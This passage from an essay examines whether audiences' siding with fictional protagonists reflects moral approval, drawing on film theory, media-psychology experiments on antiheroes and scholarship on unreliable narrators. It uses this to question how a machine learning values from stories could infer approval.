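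Here the program's task changes, because whether people side with Alex depends partly on those people. Smith describes all three levels of engagement as responses, "neither solely in the text nor solely in the spectator". A text contains clues to allegiance, and in a film the music and a character's appearance are among the strongest. A program could use them to predict whom audiences will favour, but somebody would have to check the predictions against real audiences, who may disagree. Eder (2025), in *Affective Involvement with Characters*, explains that viewers judge characters by widely shared values, especially moral ones, but also by their own desires and the concerns of their groups.

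The difference between favour and approval is the hardest to see. *Manipulating the Spectator's Moral Judgments* (Rubio Marco, 2018) discusses the film theorist Carl Plantinga's argument that films get much of their power to persuade from people's tendency to confuse moral judgements with other kinds. One of Plantinga's main examples is *Legends of the Fall*, which gives the audience many reasons to like its main character, Tristan. A viewer could easily mistake that liking for approval of his conduct.

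Approval is the hardest of the four properties for a program to determine from the text. A character who praises the hero shows only what that character thinks. Even if a program correctly identified which side a film takes, that would not establish whether the audience agrees. Smith points out that we can understand a work on its own terms without endorsing its outlook, and gives the example of *The Fountainhead* (1949), a film he calls neo-fascist. A current language model could produce a moral judgement of Tristan's behaviour, but that judgement would come from the model, not from Tristan's role in the story.

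### Do we favour the characters we approve of?

Carroll and Smith both hold that allegiance rests on moral assessment. If they are right, we could reasonably infer whom audiences think well of from whom they side with, and premise 3 would need only some evidence that audiences side with protagonists.

There are good reasons to accept their view. As Smith argues, many emotions include a moral judgement. Being angry with someone, for example, usually involves thinking that they did wrong. It would be strange if our feelings about characters were different. The moral judgement can also be relative. In the debate about antiheroes, Carroll argues that the television gangster Tony Soprano appeals to us partly because he is morally better than most of the people around him.

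But a theory based on ranking predicts that we should most favour whoever has the highest moral standing in the story. Kelly and Cumming (2022), in *Structures of Morality and Allegiance in the Character Arc Story*, argue that the theory can cope with antiheroes but fails on a much more ordinary story, that of a flawed person who becomes better. The protagonist has both good and bad impulses. The story also has what Kelly and Cumming call the moral centre, a supporting character who sets a consistently good example and "whose fate may barely interest us".

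In *Rethinking the character arc*, Rory Kelly (2016), a filmmaker who teaches at UCLA, had earlier described how these stories work. He starts with *Casablanca*. Rick, who runs a café in wartime Morocco, holds travel papers that would let the resistance leader Victor Laszlo and his wife, Ilsa, escape. Rick has two patterns of behaviour. He helps the police arrest a man who has come to him for help, and he repeatedly refuses to hand over the papers. But he also bars a notorious Nazi from gambling, and lets a penniless young couple win at roulette so they can pay for their passage to America.

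His selfishness rests on his belief that Ilsa jilted him in Paris, when in fact she had discovered that her husband was still alive. Once he learns the truth, he forgives her, arranges the couple's escape and leaves to join the fight himself. He must choose between the city as it is, represented by the corrupt Captain Renault, and the city as it should be, represented by Victor.

*The Apartment* (1960) has the same design. C. C. Baxter, an accountant, lends his flat to his bosses for their affairs because he wants a promotion. Baxter is in love with one of the women, an elevator operator named Fran. When her affair with the top boss, Sheldrake, drives her to attempt suicide in the flat, Baxter and his neighbour, Dr Dreyfuss, save her life. Dreyfuss has advised Baxter to be a mensch, a decent human being. Baxter nurses Fran, but he also protects Sheldrake by persuading the doctor not to report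 what happened. He refuses Sheldrake the key and gives up his job only near the end.

Victor and Dr Dreyfuss both fit the description of a moral centre, though Dreyfuss fits it better. Viewers have good reason to care about Victor's fate, because whether he gets out of Casablanca is one of the main questions of the plot, but few viewers of *The Apartment* wonder what happens to Dreyfuss.

Kelly (2023), in *Character Change in Mainstream Movies*, uses this pattern to argue that something other than approval must explain why viewers side with the protagonist. These films make an ideal clear and show the protagonist repeatedly falling short of it. If viewers sided with Baxter because they approved of him, they would have to think him good already, and his becoming better would be meaningless. Yet they side with him well before he reforms. Kelly suggests that one factor is concern for the protagonist,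 who is suffering in every film in the study.

Carroll and Smith have several possible replies. The simplest is that viewers approve of Baxter on the whole, even while he is lending out the flat. He works hard, apologises to his neighbours for the noise and, unlike his bosses, wants more from Fran than an affair. This makes him better than Sheldrake but not better than Dreyfuss, and the theory predicts that we favour the best character most.

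They could also say that viewers overrate Baxter because he is funny and lonely. Kelly and Cumming accept that such factors can influence viewers' moral assessments without their noticing. Smith distinguishes our quick moral reactions from the judgements we reach when we think a story over. This reply works well for some films, but it is of limited use for a reform story, which requires viewers to see that the protagonist is doing wrong.

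A more promising reply is to treat morality as a threshold. Viewers have to find a character good enough to side with, and other things then determine how much they care. Smith's original conditions for allegiance already suggest this, since they include access to the character's mind and an understanding of the context. *The Apartment* provides plenty of both for Baxter and very little for Dreyfuss. But accepting this reply means giving up the prediction that caused the trouble, that the order in which we favour characters matches their moral order. Kelly and Cumming recommend giving it up.

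Some reform stories seem to fit the original theory. Grčki observes that we sympathise with Scrooge at the end of *A Christmas Carol* and not at the beginning, so our sympathy comes with his moral change. But many readers probably begin to sympathise earlier, when the first spirit shows him as a lonely boy left behind at school, before he has done anything to earn it.

### Sympathy without approval

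*In Sympathy with Narrative Characters*, by the philosopher Alessandro Giovannelli, offers a rival explanation. Sympathy in its fullest form, according to Giovannelli, combines empathy and concern. Empathy means imagining the character's situation from the inside, and he defines concern as adopting the character's relevant goals in imagination.

The word "relevant" matters here because a viewer can adopt one of a villain's goals without accepting his view that other people's lives are worth little or nothing. Suppose a villain escapes from jail and is overjoyed. A viewer may imagine the joy and, for the moment, want him to stay free. Giovannelli separates a desire *that* something happen from a desire *to do* something about it, and sympathy requires only the first, so the viewer need not be inclined to help. We can therefore be happy for a villain and slightly embarrassed about it afterwards.

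This account also explains the moral centre well. Giovannelli notes that when good characters at the edge of a story suffer, we may wish them well without imagining what it is like to be them. Our concern for a protagonist is different because it involves imagining being that person. If this is right, viewers favour Baxter over Dreyfuss, despite Dreyfuss's better character, because the film lets them imagine being Baxter.

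Moral judgement still affects sympathy. Giovannelli thinks we resist adopting goals that seem too alien or too wrong, such as a sadist's enjoyment of someone else's pain, which would explain the reaction to *Maniac*. If so, moral judgement mostly limits the sympathy that a story does much to produce by following a character.

Giovannelli's examples are mostly responses to particular moments, such as an escape or a death, but allegiance can last for a whole film. Eder suggests that feeling for a character and feeling with them together form the basis of a more lasting disposition to take their side. That seems plausible for Baxter, whose humiliations viewers share from the opening minutes.

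An audience's favour is fairly good evidence that it approves of the character if Carroll and Smith are right, but if Giovannelli is right, it shows little more than that the audience did not find the character's goals too repugnant to share for a while. The threshold reply is close to Giovannelli's position.

### What a reformed hero would teach

Riedl treated antiheroes as rare exceptions that a learning system would outweigh. But Rick and Baxter are likeable men in conventional films, and both end up doing the right thing, so they are not exceptions of that kind. Kelly describes arcs like theirs as "all but obligatory" in Hollywood since the 1960s, even in genres that once did without them. In the 1953 film of *War of the Worlds*, people face an alien invasion, and in Steven Spielberg's 2005 version the hero also becomes a better father.

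Films in which the protagonist has a change of heart are awkward for a machine that earns reward by acting like the protagonist. The change usually comes in the last part of the film, because the writers delay it to create suspense. Halfway through *Casablanca*, Rick rejects a chance to accept the truth about Ilsa. Later he helps the young couple at the roulette table and seems about to reform, but then he refuses Victor the papers. For much of the film, then, such a protagonist behaves in ways he will eventually give up. Suppose that *The Apartment* showed Baxter handing over his key nine times and refusing once. A machine that earned a point for each matching act would learn to hand over the key, although the whole film leads up to the refusal.

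If the designers counted only what the protagonist does after changing, they would lose Rick's earlier kindnesses, and they would need to know that the change was for the better. As Grčki recounts, Michael Corleone in *The Godfather* begins by wanting nothing to do with his family's criminal business and ends as its ruthless head. A program that learned only from late behaviour would learn from Michael's worst conduct as well as Baxter's best.

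The problem remains even when the protagonists are the moral centre. Smith treats the McKennas as the moral centre of *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, and they keep the audience's sympathy throughout. But after the kidnapping Ben pressures Jo into taking tranquillisers, and Smith thinks this makes his control over her look sinister. Viewers can side with Ben for the entire film without wanting anyone to copy how he treats Jo in that scene.

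In *The Apartment*, Dreyfuss would be a better role model than Baxter for most of the story. But he appears in far fewer scenes, so a program has less to learn from. A program that ranked characters only by how often they appear, or by how much of the plot depends on their aims, would have no basis for choosing him.

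## Why audiences side with characters whose acts they condemn

Media psychologists have argued for half a century about whether siding with a character depends on moral approval, and unlike philosophers, they have the advantage of being able to ask audiences. Their leading theory holds that people like a protagonist because they approve of what the protagonist does, which is close to Carroll and Smith's view.

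### From an act to a hope

In affective disposition theory, a "disposition" is a viewer's liking or dislike of a character. Grizzard, Francemone and Frazer write in *Affective Disposition Theory* that the theory began as an explanation of why people find things funny and grew into a leading theory in media psychology. Its main author, Dolf Zillmann, thought of viewers as "untiring moral monitors" of how characters behave.

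*Moral Intuition Prominence in Narratives Shapes Audience Attention and Affective Dispositions* (Baldwin, 2022) lays out Zillmann's model in seven stages. Suppose a character borrows a friend's car and returns it with a full tank. The viewer notices the act and its apparent purpose (stage 1), approves of it (stage 2) and comes to like the character (stage 3). The viewer then hopes things will go well for her and fears they won't (stage 4). Something happens to her (stage 5), and the viewer is glad or sorry about it (stage 6) and judges whether she deserved it (stage 7). People enjoy a story more if they think the ending is just. The same process leads viewers to dislike a villain and hope for the villain's downfall.

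The car example comes from an experiment in *Moral Intuitions* (Eden and Tamborini, 2017), in which people read a short story about a borrower who returned the car with either a full or an empty tank. Readers' approval of the behaviour accounted for the link between what the borrower did and how much readers liked the borrower, as the first three stages predict.

A machine would have to infer approval from liking, which is a weaker inference than the reverse. Even if approval reliably produces liking, liking is good evidence of approval only when little else produces it.

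### When liking comes first

Arthur Raney, a media psychologist at Florida State University, argued in 2004 that audiences can also decide a character is good before they judge what the character does. Janicke and Raney (2015) restate the argument in *Exploring the Role of Identification and Moral Disengagement*. People who have seen many stories know how they tend to go, and they sort the characters into good and bad early on. They expect the good ones to behave well and interpret their behaviour accordingly. On this view, "protagonists are judged to be moral because they are protagonists".

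If Raney is right, narrative role predicts the audience's approval, which is consistent with premise 3, the claim that tellers and audiences approve of what protagonists do. But the role also helps cause that approval, so audiences might approve less of the same act if a minor character did it. Customers queuing behind a robot in a pharmacy would not see it as the protagonist, so they would judge its conduct without the allowance they make for a hero.

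*Character Gender and Disposition Formation in Narratives* describes an experiment that separates first impressions from judgements of conduct. The researchers showed 270 students a picture of a character before telling them any story. Some saw a hero type, with light clothes and a relaxed face, and others saw a villain type, with black clothes, a stern look and a scar. The students rated the hero type 4.48 and the villain type 3.20 on a seven-point scale of morality, and the character's looks accounted for 38% of the variation in these ratings. The study also compared male and female characters, and found that people reacted more strongly to what the women did.

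The students then read that a runaway trolley was about to kill five workers. The character either pulled a lever, which saved the five but killed one other worker, or did nothing. Students approved more of pulling the lever than of doing nothing (4.99 versus 3.85). Whether the character looked like a hero or a villain made no detectable difference. Two of the three experiments using these materials found no sign that the first impression affected approval of the act.

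This is good evidence for Zillmann, because a cue about a character's role changed what the students thought of the character but had no detectable effect on what they thought of the deed. It is only a limited test of Raney's idea, because the students had barely met the character, and Raney's argument matters most for characters viewers have grown fond of over many hours.

### Varying liking and morality separately

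A more direct test is to vary how much people like a character independently of how good the character is. *The Gordian Knot of Disposition Theory* reports an experiment of this kind with six conditions. The character was a hero, an antihero or a villain, and the researchers tried to make participants feel either positive or negative about that character. Each participant saw one version and rated how much they liked the character and how moral the character was.

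People liked the character more when the character was made more moral, and they also judged the character more moral when the character was made more likeable. The researchers conclude that disposition theory is right to link liking with moral judgment, which seems fair. But Raney's reversal also predicts the second effect. That effect makes it harder to avoid the whole problem by asking audiences whether the hero behaved well, because some of the approval they report will come from liking the hero.

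*A comprehensive experimental test of the affective disposition theory of drama* (Grizzard, Francemone and colleagues, 2023) was a larger test that followed the whole process from act to ending, with predictions registered in advance. It used eight versions of a three-act story, independently varying whether the character behaved morally or immorally in the first act, whether the character did so in the third, and whether the story ended well or badly for the character. Much of the theory held up. Good behaviour in the first act made readers like the character, and readers who liked the character hoped for a happy ending. Their enjoyment of the ending depended on how it matched their feelings. The theory explained readers' immediate reaction to the ending better than their opinion of the story as a whole.

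Participants wanted the characters they liked to do immoral things when those things would improve the characters' chances. Suppose a woman cares for her sick neighbour early in a story and can later save herself by framing an innocent colleague. Readers who like her for helping the neighbour may hope that she frames the colleague. Their liking rests on moral approval, as Zillmann says, yet it leads them to hope for an act they might condemn in anyone else. A machine that learns from protagonists and mistakes this hope for approval would be rewarded for framing the colleague.

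### How far liking can bend a judgement

Zillmann's theory has always allowed that liking a character biases later moral judgements, within limits. Matthews, of Ohio State University, was the first to show where those limits were, in three experiments. He borrowed a procedure from research on attitudes, in which people work through a series of positions arranged in order, to show where acceptance gives way to rejection. The limits depended on how serious the wrong was, whether the character was a hero or an average person, and whether a hero was pure or morally mixed.

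Audiences probably forgive small wrongs most easily, so their liking for a character is probably least reliable as a guide to whether a small wrong is acceptable. Few viewers would excuse a hero for poisoning a pharmacist, but many would barely notice the hero lying to one to save time. Small wrongs are also the kind an errand robot would have the most opportunities to commit.

Several other studies show that bad behaviour lowers a character's standing with the audience. *The Impact of Moral Expectancy Violations on Audiences' Parasocial Relationships* surveyed adults before and after the release of a new film in a popular series. They became less attached to characters who behaved immorally in the film. A lapse can even do more damage to the standing of a very good character. *How Moral Expectancy Violations Influence Audiences' Affective Dispositions Toward Characters* reports four studies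 using a specially built interactive story, in which people scrutinised moral paragons especially hard and stayed suspicious of characters they despised. Outside fiction, SWPS University's *Does moral conduct impact likability of an individual* reports that relevant moral information can reduce or even remove the effect of liking on judgements of someone's character.

An experiment with Spider-Man gives a sense of the size of the penalty. Grall (2015), in *Why Do We Like Morally Ambiguous Characters*, describes how Bowman, Roman and Knoster gave people new stories about a superhero whom they already liked. In some versions Spider-Man helps a child, and in others he kills a defeated and unarmed criminal. The researchers also varied his past. He had either failed to stop the burglar who went on to kill his uncle, as in a fuller version of the comic's own story, or tried to rob a bank and then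 killed his uncle himself. These were the changes in how much people liked him:

| | Usual past | Criminal past |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a child | −0.50 | −1.03 |
| Kills the criminal | −1.48 | −1.90 |

Bowman and colleagues had expected a criminal past to soften the effect of the killing, because a more complicated hero would be harder to judge, but it did so only slightly. The killing lowered Spider-Man's score by an extra 0.98 points with his usual past and 0.87 with the criminal one, and the criminal past by itself took off about half a point. Grall suggests that people ask what caused the behaviour, and so attribute one bad act by a good man to his circumstances but a second to his character. That is a sensible way to judge a person, but it also means that an isolated wrong by a well-behaved protagonist, which most stories with a decent hero contain, will reduce the audience's liking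 comparatively little and will be hard to detect from how much they like him.

### Experiments with antiheroes

An antihero is a protagonist with serious moral faults whom the story still invites its audience to side with. Tony Soprano is the usual example. Many people like him, although a strict reading of Zillmann's theory predicts that nobody would.

*When Good Characters Do Bad Things* (Krakowiak and Oliver, 2012) compared good, bad and morally mixed characters in an experiment with 313 people. People liked the mixed characters less than the good ones but enjoyed their stories just as much, because the stories were equally absorbing and suspenseful. So an audience's enjoyment of a story is a worse guide to approval than its liking of the character. A program that used box-office takings or viewing figures to decide which protagonists to copy would be relying on a measure of enjoyment,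 not of liking or approval. However, Janicke and Raney cite an earlier study by Raney and colleagues with a different result for liking, in which viewers liked the protagonist more in a clip framed as an antihero story than in one framed as a hero story.

Janicke and Raney's study used the television series *24*, in which the agent Jack Bauer takes moral shortcuts to protect his country and his family. They showed a 42-minute summary of the first season to 40 fans and 61 people who didn't follow the series. In the last scene, Bauer shoots the main villain, who he wrongly believes has killed his daughter. Fans enjoyed the summary much more, rating it 8.00 against 5.85 on an 11-point scale.

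Among fans, the best predictor of enjoyment was sympathy for Bauer. Its standardised coefficient was 0.61, meaning that enjoyment rose by 0.61 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in sympathy when the other ratings stayed the same. The coefficient for moral approval of Bauer's behaviour was −0.39, so, other things being equal, fans enjoyed watching him more when they thought he had behaved worse. Among the other viewers, moral approval made no significant difference, and enjoyment depended on finding Bauer attractive company and being able to imagine themselves in his position.

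When asked whether Bauer had behaved correctly, the fans who enjoyed the summary most tended to say no. Janicke and Raney interpret this negative coefficient as moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for excusing or reinterpreting a wrong act so that it no longer counts against the person who did it. That reading is strange, because a fan who had excused Bauer would presumably say yes. The result looks more like fans condemning what Bauer does and siding with him anyway. But it comes from only 40 fans, and with seven overlapping ratings in the same calculation, the signs could easily change in another sample. If it replicates, it is close to the worst case for a machine that infers approval from the fans' loyalty.

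### What excusing looks like

Krakowiak and Tsay, in *The Role of Moral Disengagement*, measured excuses more directly. Their 312 students read a short story about Craig, who is climbing Mount Everest. Craig helps a stranded climber, but he has also embezzled money, and he and another man leave a companion named Jon behind. The students then rated how much they agreed with excuses that matched Bandura's categories, such as that Jon would be safe anyway, that stealing from a company isn't as bad as stealing from a person, or that the company was at fault for letting itself be robbed.

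Students who accepted more of these excuses liked Craig more. The coefficient was 0.40, so excusing accounted for about 16% of the differences in liking. Those who liked him more also enjoyed the story more. Krakowiak and Tsay conclude that people manage to enjoy such characters by excusing them. But the students filled in both sets of ratings after reading, so some may have excused Craig because they already liked him.

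The typical student rejected the excuses but felt roughly neutral about Craig. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the excuses averaged 2.34 and liking for Craig averaged 4.11. Krakowiak and Tsay note that students may have been reluctant to admit to excusing theft. Students who agreed more with the excuses tended to like Craig more, but most don't seem to have needed the excuses much to tolerate him.

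Labelling the story as true or as fiction also made no difference, although the researchers had expected readers to be more lenient when nobody real got hurt. Students who readily excused bad behaviour in everyday life also excused more of Craig's (a coefficient of 0.49).

*Modeling the antihero narrative enjoyment process* (2018) offers similar evidence from 234 people who each watched one of three feature-length antihero films. Viewers who were more willing to accept violence in general found it easier to excuse the protagonist. Those who excused him tended to identify with him and like him, and those who liked him tended to enjoy the film more. Their liking seemed to come from identification rather than moral judgement. If a program learned from how warmly audiences received these films, it would partly be learning how much violence those audiences tolerate. People who choose violent films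 may tolerate more of it than the people in a pharmacy.

### Siding with someone while objecting to what they do

The evidence so far that the same person can condemn a character's acts and stay loyal to the character is statistical. In *Audience Understanding of and Allegiance to Fictional Antihero Characters*, Seipel asked people to explain their responses through focus groups, long interviews and thought-listing exercises. Viewers worked hard to justify and forgive the antiheroes they cared about, but they also objected openly to the immoral acts while continuing to support the character. Some separated a character's roles, for example supporting a woman as a mother but opposing her as a queen. Many hoped that the character would improve, or just survive.

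This mechanism differs from moral disengagement, in which a viewer excuses a murder and no longer thinks it wrong. That viewer both sides with the character and approves of the act, although the approval is dubious. The viewer Seipel describes sides with the character while still thinking the murder wrong, so even a precise measure of this viewer's loyalty would not be evidence about the morality of the murder.

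An exchange after Seipel presented the work suggests that being the protagonist helps an antihero win the audience's support. A questioner brought up Frank Castle, a violent vigilante who opposes the hero in one season of *Daredevil* and then has his own series, *The Punisher*. The questioner rooted for the hero in *Daredevil* and for Castle in *The Punisher*, in each case because that character was the lead. A member of the research team answered that audiences are probably more motivated to understand protagonists because they are central to the story, and guessed that people are less likely to root for Tony Soprano's gang than for Tony. This is only one viewer's experience and one researcher's guess, and Seipel's studies could not settle the matter because all the antiheroes in them seem to have been protagonists. Castle is still a natural test case, because if his methods are much the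 same in both series, the viewer's change of sides can't have come from a change in moral opinion of those methods.

Small decisions about presentation also affect whether audiences side with a character. *A penchant for the immoral* (Oliver, Bilandzic and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, one with the series *House of Cards* and one with a written story. When the main character spoke directly to the audience, people felt more as though they were interacting with the character, and more like accomplices. Those feelings predicted stronger identification, which generally went with more liking whether the character was more or less moral. A few remarks to the camera can therefore win a character some support without changing how the character treats anyone else in the story.

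### Five explanations, and what a machine would learn from each

Critics and psychologists have offered several explanations of the antihero's appeal. These are compatible, and most are probably true of some character, but they differ in what a machine could infer when audiences side with an antihero.

Carroll argues that Tony Soprano appeals to audiences because he is the best of a bad lot. Grčki objects that Alex in *A Clockwork Orange* and Patrick Bateman in *American Psycho* are the worst people in their fictional worlds. But Grčki also says that we don't sympathise with them, which is what Carroll would predict, so these two cases don't count against him. Walter White, the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad* who becomes a drug lord, is a better counterexample. Grčki says we sympathise with him at first because he is dying and his family looks down on him, and neither reason depends on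 his being morally better than other characters. Where Carroll is right, the audience's loyalty does reflect a moral judgment, but only that the character is better than those around him. A machine that missed the comparison would learn that gangsters' conduct is acceptable.

A second explanation is that the story keeps the victims out of sight or gives the audience reasons not to care about them. A story can use the excuses Bandura lists by describing the cruelty in mild terms, spreading the responsibility, playing down the harm, or making the victims seem less than human or to blame for what happens to them. Shafer and Raney (2012), in *Exploring How We Enjoy Antihero Narratives*, found in three studies that such cues affect how people enjoy antihero stories.

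A story can also influence the audience's judgement by stressing one value over another. In Baldwin's experiment, viewers saw a story in which two values conflicted. The more the story emphasized the main value, the less viewers had the other in mind, and the less that other value affected whether they approved of the protagonist's choice. In these cases people may sincerely approve of what the protagonist does, so premise 3 would be true of them. But they are approving of the act as told in a story that plays down one of the values at stake. Their approval is unlikely to last once a robot does the same thing to a real person who can object.

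The most familiar explanation is that these characters are charming and competent. PsyPost's *The beautiful is moral stereotype may be an illusion* reports research suggesting that attractive women seem more moral mainly because people like them more. If being liked makes strangers seem more moral, it presumably does the same, to some extent, for fictional gangsters. On competence, *Disposition Development in Drama* (Eden, Grizzard and Lewis, 2011) mentions a 1950s study of how adolescents told the heroes of westerns from the villains. The heroes were polite, helpful and good with a gun, and only the first two traits concern how they treated people. A machine trained on which characters these adolescents favoured would have no reason to separate skill with a gun from the other two traits, and might learn to classify it as a virtue.

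Genre habits are the explanation closest to Raney's own. People learn what kind of story they are watching and adjust what they expect of its hero. Shafer and Raney found that seeing one antihero story changes how people respond to similar ones, and that moral judgement may matter less to enjoying such stories than Zillmann's theory predicts. Regular viewers of heist films stop holding the robbery against the robbers, but only within the genre. They would still report a real bank robbery, so a machine that mistook their tolerance for approval would need to learn where that tolerance ends. The films give the machine little help with this, because most of them are built around the robbery.

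Most of these explanations should fail for a type of character that the philosopher A. W. Eaton calls the "rough hero". According to Grčki's account of Eaton's definition, a rough hero has grievous faults that are central to who he is, often means to do wrong, and feels no remorse. His virtues don't outweigh his vices. The story doesn't ask the audience to forgive him and offers no excuse such as misfortune or ignorance. Eaton's examples include Hannibal Lecter and Heathcliff. If people side with such a character while seeing him clearly, they haven't excused him and don't think him good on balance. A machine could learn from their siding with him at most that he is fascinating. Eaton's definition concerns what the work asks of audiences, so it doesn't establish whether they actually see these characters so clearly.

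### Is "antihero" a useful category?

Grčki thinks that the category of antihero explains very little, partly because nobody has given it clear moral criteria. If an antihero is someone who would repel us in real life, then Macbeth and Homer's Agamemnon qualify, and if moral ambiguity is enough, so does nearly every complex character ever written. He also objects that the category lumps together characters whom we follow for unrelated reasons. Eaton's list includes both Michael Corleone and Gus Fring, a drug trafficker in *Breaking Bad*. According to Grčki, we sympathise with Michael because he is the protagonist and we want him to defeat enemies who are at least as bad. We sympathise with Fring, the main antagonist, because he is in some ways better than Walter White and exposes White's hypocrisy.

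The complaints are largely justified, and they also apply to the experiments. Jack Bauer breaks rules to stop terrorists, while Craig the climber embezzles money, and it would be surprising if one psychological process explained reactions to both. Seipel, answering a similar question, said that earlier attempts to sort antiheroes into types had mostly failed, partly because viewers see the same character differently at different points in the story.

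Grčki suggests that we sympathise with characters like Tony Soprano, though not with outright villains, as we do with tragic heroes. The comparison comes from Smith, who took it from the eighteenth-century critic Lessing. A tragic hero has both virtues and vices and is ordinary enough for us to recognise as one of ourselves, so we pity him and fear that what happens to him could happen to us.

This may well be a better account of Tony Soprano than those that treat him as a puzzle. But it does not make siding with a character any more like approving of what he does. Nobody who watches a tragedy in Lessing's way leaves wanting to do what the hero did, because part of the fear is of becoming like him. A machine that copied tragic heroes because audiences pity them would be imitating the conduct that frightened those audiences.

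### How much of liking morality explains

People do like characters more when they approve of the characters' behaviour, and nearly every experiment that varied the behaviour has found this, so none of the above makes Zillmann's theory wrong. The open question is how much of liking remains unexplained after accounting for moral judgement. *Disposition Development in Drama* reports some of the most useful figures on this.

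Eden, Grizzard and Lewis had 46 students watch *Sorority Forever*, a suspense series that came out online in 90-second episodes. The students met once a week for eight weeks and rated how morally each character had behaved and how much they liked that character. Five characters appeared often enough to analyse, and the researchers sorted them into good, ambiguous and bad. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale, with the share of the differences in liking that moral ratings could explain:

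| Characters | Morality | Liking | Liking explained by morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (one) | 5.21 | 5.47 | 20% |
| Ambiguous (two) | 4.15 | 4.50 | 21% |
| Bad (two) | 2.50 | 2.66 | 32% |

The last column concerns differences among viewers. Students differed in how much they liked the good character, and their views of how moral she was account for a fifth of those differences. That leaves between 68% and 80% for everything else, including charm, story alignment, personal taste and carelessness in filling in the forms. Because of the carelessness, the true share that moral judgment leaves unexplained must be somewhat smaller.

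The other two columns fit the theory much better. Ranking the characters by how much the students liked them gives almost the same order as ranking them by morality, so a program could have used liking to predict which of the five characters the students thought best. This may be because the series followed convention and made its good character the protagonist. The story was told from her point of view and she had the most time on screen, so nobody can tell how much of her popularity came from her conduct and how much from her role. Eden, Grizzard and Lewis recommend that later studies use a main character whose morality varies.

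However, a reward function needs more than a ranking of characters. In the fifth week of the series, plot events led the students to rate the two bad characters' behaviour above that of the two ambiguous characters, by 3.69 to 3.01, but they still liked the ambiguous pair better, by 4.12 to 3.18. A machine that copied the characters the students liked more would have copied the pair whose behaviour they rated lower that week.

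## Unreliable narrators and ironic texts

The students who watched *Sorority Forever* could see how its characters behaved and judge for themselves, but readers of a first-person novel usually can't, because everything they know about the protagonist comes from the protagonist. Such a narrator is central to the plot and has about as much story alignment as a character can get. The narrator also chooses most of the words that carry a moral judgement, such as "honest" or "deserved". Those words would be the easiest evidence of approval for a program to use, even though the author may have written the whole book to expose the narrator.

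In Ambrose Bierce's short story "Oil of Dog" (1911), the narrator recalls how, as a boy, he helped his "honest" mother throw babies into a river, which he assumes nature "had thoughtfully provided for the purpose". A program that took his words at face value would learn that honest women dispose of babies in rivers.

### The author behind the narrator

The critic Wayne Booth gave the standard account of unreliable narrators in 1961. His "implied author" is the outlook a reader infers from the whole text, which may differ from the narrator's outlook and from the real author's. *Unreliability*, a reference article from the University of Hamburg, quotes his definition, under which narrators are reliable if their words and actions fit "the norms of the work" (meaning the implied author's norms) and unreliable if they don't. Booth thought unreliable narrators were more often mistaken about events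 or about their own qualities than lying.

James Phelan later divided the narrator's work into reporting, interpreting and evaluating, and pointed out that a narrator can do each of these wrongly or insufficiently. Suppose a man skips the queue at a pharmacy and shows the pharmacist a knife, and she trembles with fear as she gives him his pills without payment. When he tells the story, he misreports if he says he paid, and underreports if he leaves out the knife. He misinterprets if he thinks she trembled from cold, and underinterprets if he mentions the trembling without wondering about it. He misevaluates if he says he did her a favour by being quick, and underevaluates if he admits only to having been a little abrupt.

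These faults can occur separately. *Unreliability* notes that narrators very commonly report events accurately but misinterpret or misjudge them. A program might catch false reports by looking for contradictions between reported facts, but it may find none if the man describes the knife accurately and calls his conduct good manners.

Critics have proposed other signs, such as a clash between the narrator's views and those of other characters, or contradictions in the narrator's language. But in a first-person story the reader has only the narrator's account, and so must always infer the implied author's norms.

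### Which reading should a machine learn?

If readers have to infer those norms, unreliability may depend on the reader. Ansgar Nünning argued in 1999 that the grounds for calling a narrator unreliable come at least as much from the reader's mind as from the text. His example was Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, whose narrator, Humbert Humbert, abuses a twelve-year-old girl and describes it as love. Nünning wrote that "a pederast would not find anything wrong" with the novel. Tamar Yacobi, who had pioneered this approach, treats unreliability as one of several hypotheses readers use to explain something odd in a text. They may also decide that the author made a mistake, that the genre requires it, or that the fictional world works differently from ours.

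Suppose 100 people read a novel in which a soldier describes a massacre with pride. Seventy think the author is condemning him, and 30 think the author admires him. On Booth's account, the novel has one correct label, so if the author meant to condemn the soldier, the 30 have misread the book and a learner should discard their answers. That learner needs evidence about the author's design, such as the ending and the conventions the author was using. On Nünning's 1999 account, a learner needs surveys to predict both responses and which readers will have them, and the right prediction changes when the readership does.

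*Unreliability* sides with Booth and notes that Yacobi and Nünning both fall back on his standard when they discuss how readers detect an unreliable narrator, though Nünning later tried to combine the two approaches. Booth's standard seems right for what an author was trying to communicate. But a pharmacy robot needs the approval of the people around it, and the implied author of a propaganda novel may have appalling norms. Readers' responses are closer to what the robot needs, but they include those of people who missed the irony, as many viewers of one television comedy did with its bigoted main character. It is probably best to record what a book endorses separately from whether people agree with it.

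### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

A passage from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) shows how much a reader has to supply. Huck, a boy of about thirteen, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck sets out to report Jim, but when he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, he lies to protect him.

Back on the raft, Huck feels low because "I knowed very well I had done wrong". He decides it is no use trying to learn to do right, since nobody started him properly when he was little. Then he realizes he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up. He reasons that doing right is more trouble than doing wrong and "the wages is just the same", so he decides to do whatever is handiest from now on.

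| What a literal reader would learn | The clue against it | What the reader must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Jim was wrong, and giving him up would have been right | By "right", Huck means betraying a friend | Jim would be returned to slavery, and slavery is wrong |
| Huck does wrong because of his poor upbringing | A respectable upbringing would have taught him to hand Jim over | Law and respectable opinion in the slave states treated helping a slave escape as theft, and Twain published the book about twenty years after abolition |
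| If right and wrong feel the same, people may do whatever is convenient | Huck expects to feel bad about giving Jim up, though he thinks it is his duty | People can feel guilty about doing their supposed duty when it harms someone they care about |

None of these clues is much use without the knowledge in the last column. One standard sign of an unreliable narrator, a clash between his view and other characters' views, would even mislead a program here. Huck thinks he has done wrong, and the slave hunters and nearly everyone respectable in his world would agree. Jim, who has just called him the best friend he ever had, is the exception. A program that counted opinions would therefore conclude that Huck's conscience is right.

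A narrator's unreliability doesn't show that the author disapproves of the narrator. Phelan distinguishes between unreliability that distances readers from a narrator and unreliability that brings them closer. One kind that brings them closer is "sincere but misguided self-deprecation", which fits Huck very well. Huck judges himself too harshly and Humbert too kindly, so a machine has to work out the direction of the error as well as notice it.

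Ignoring what narrators say and copying only what they do is safer with some narrators but not with others. A machine that copied Huck's actions would protect Jim, while one that believed his words would hand Jim over. The same approach fails with Humbert, because his actions are worse than his words.

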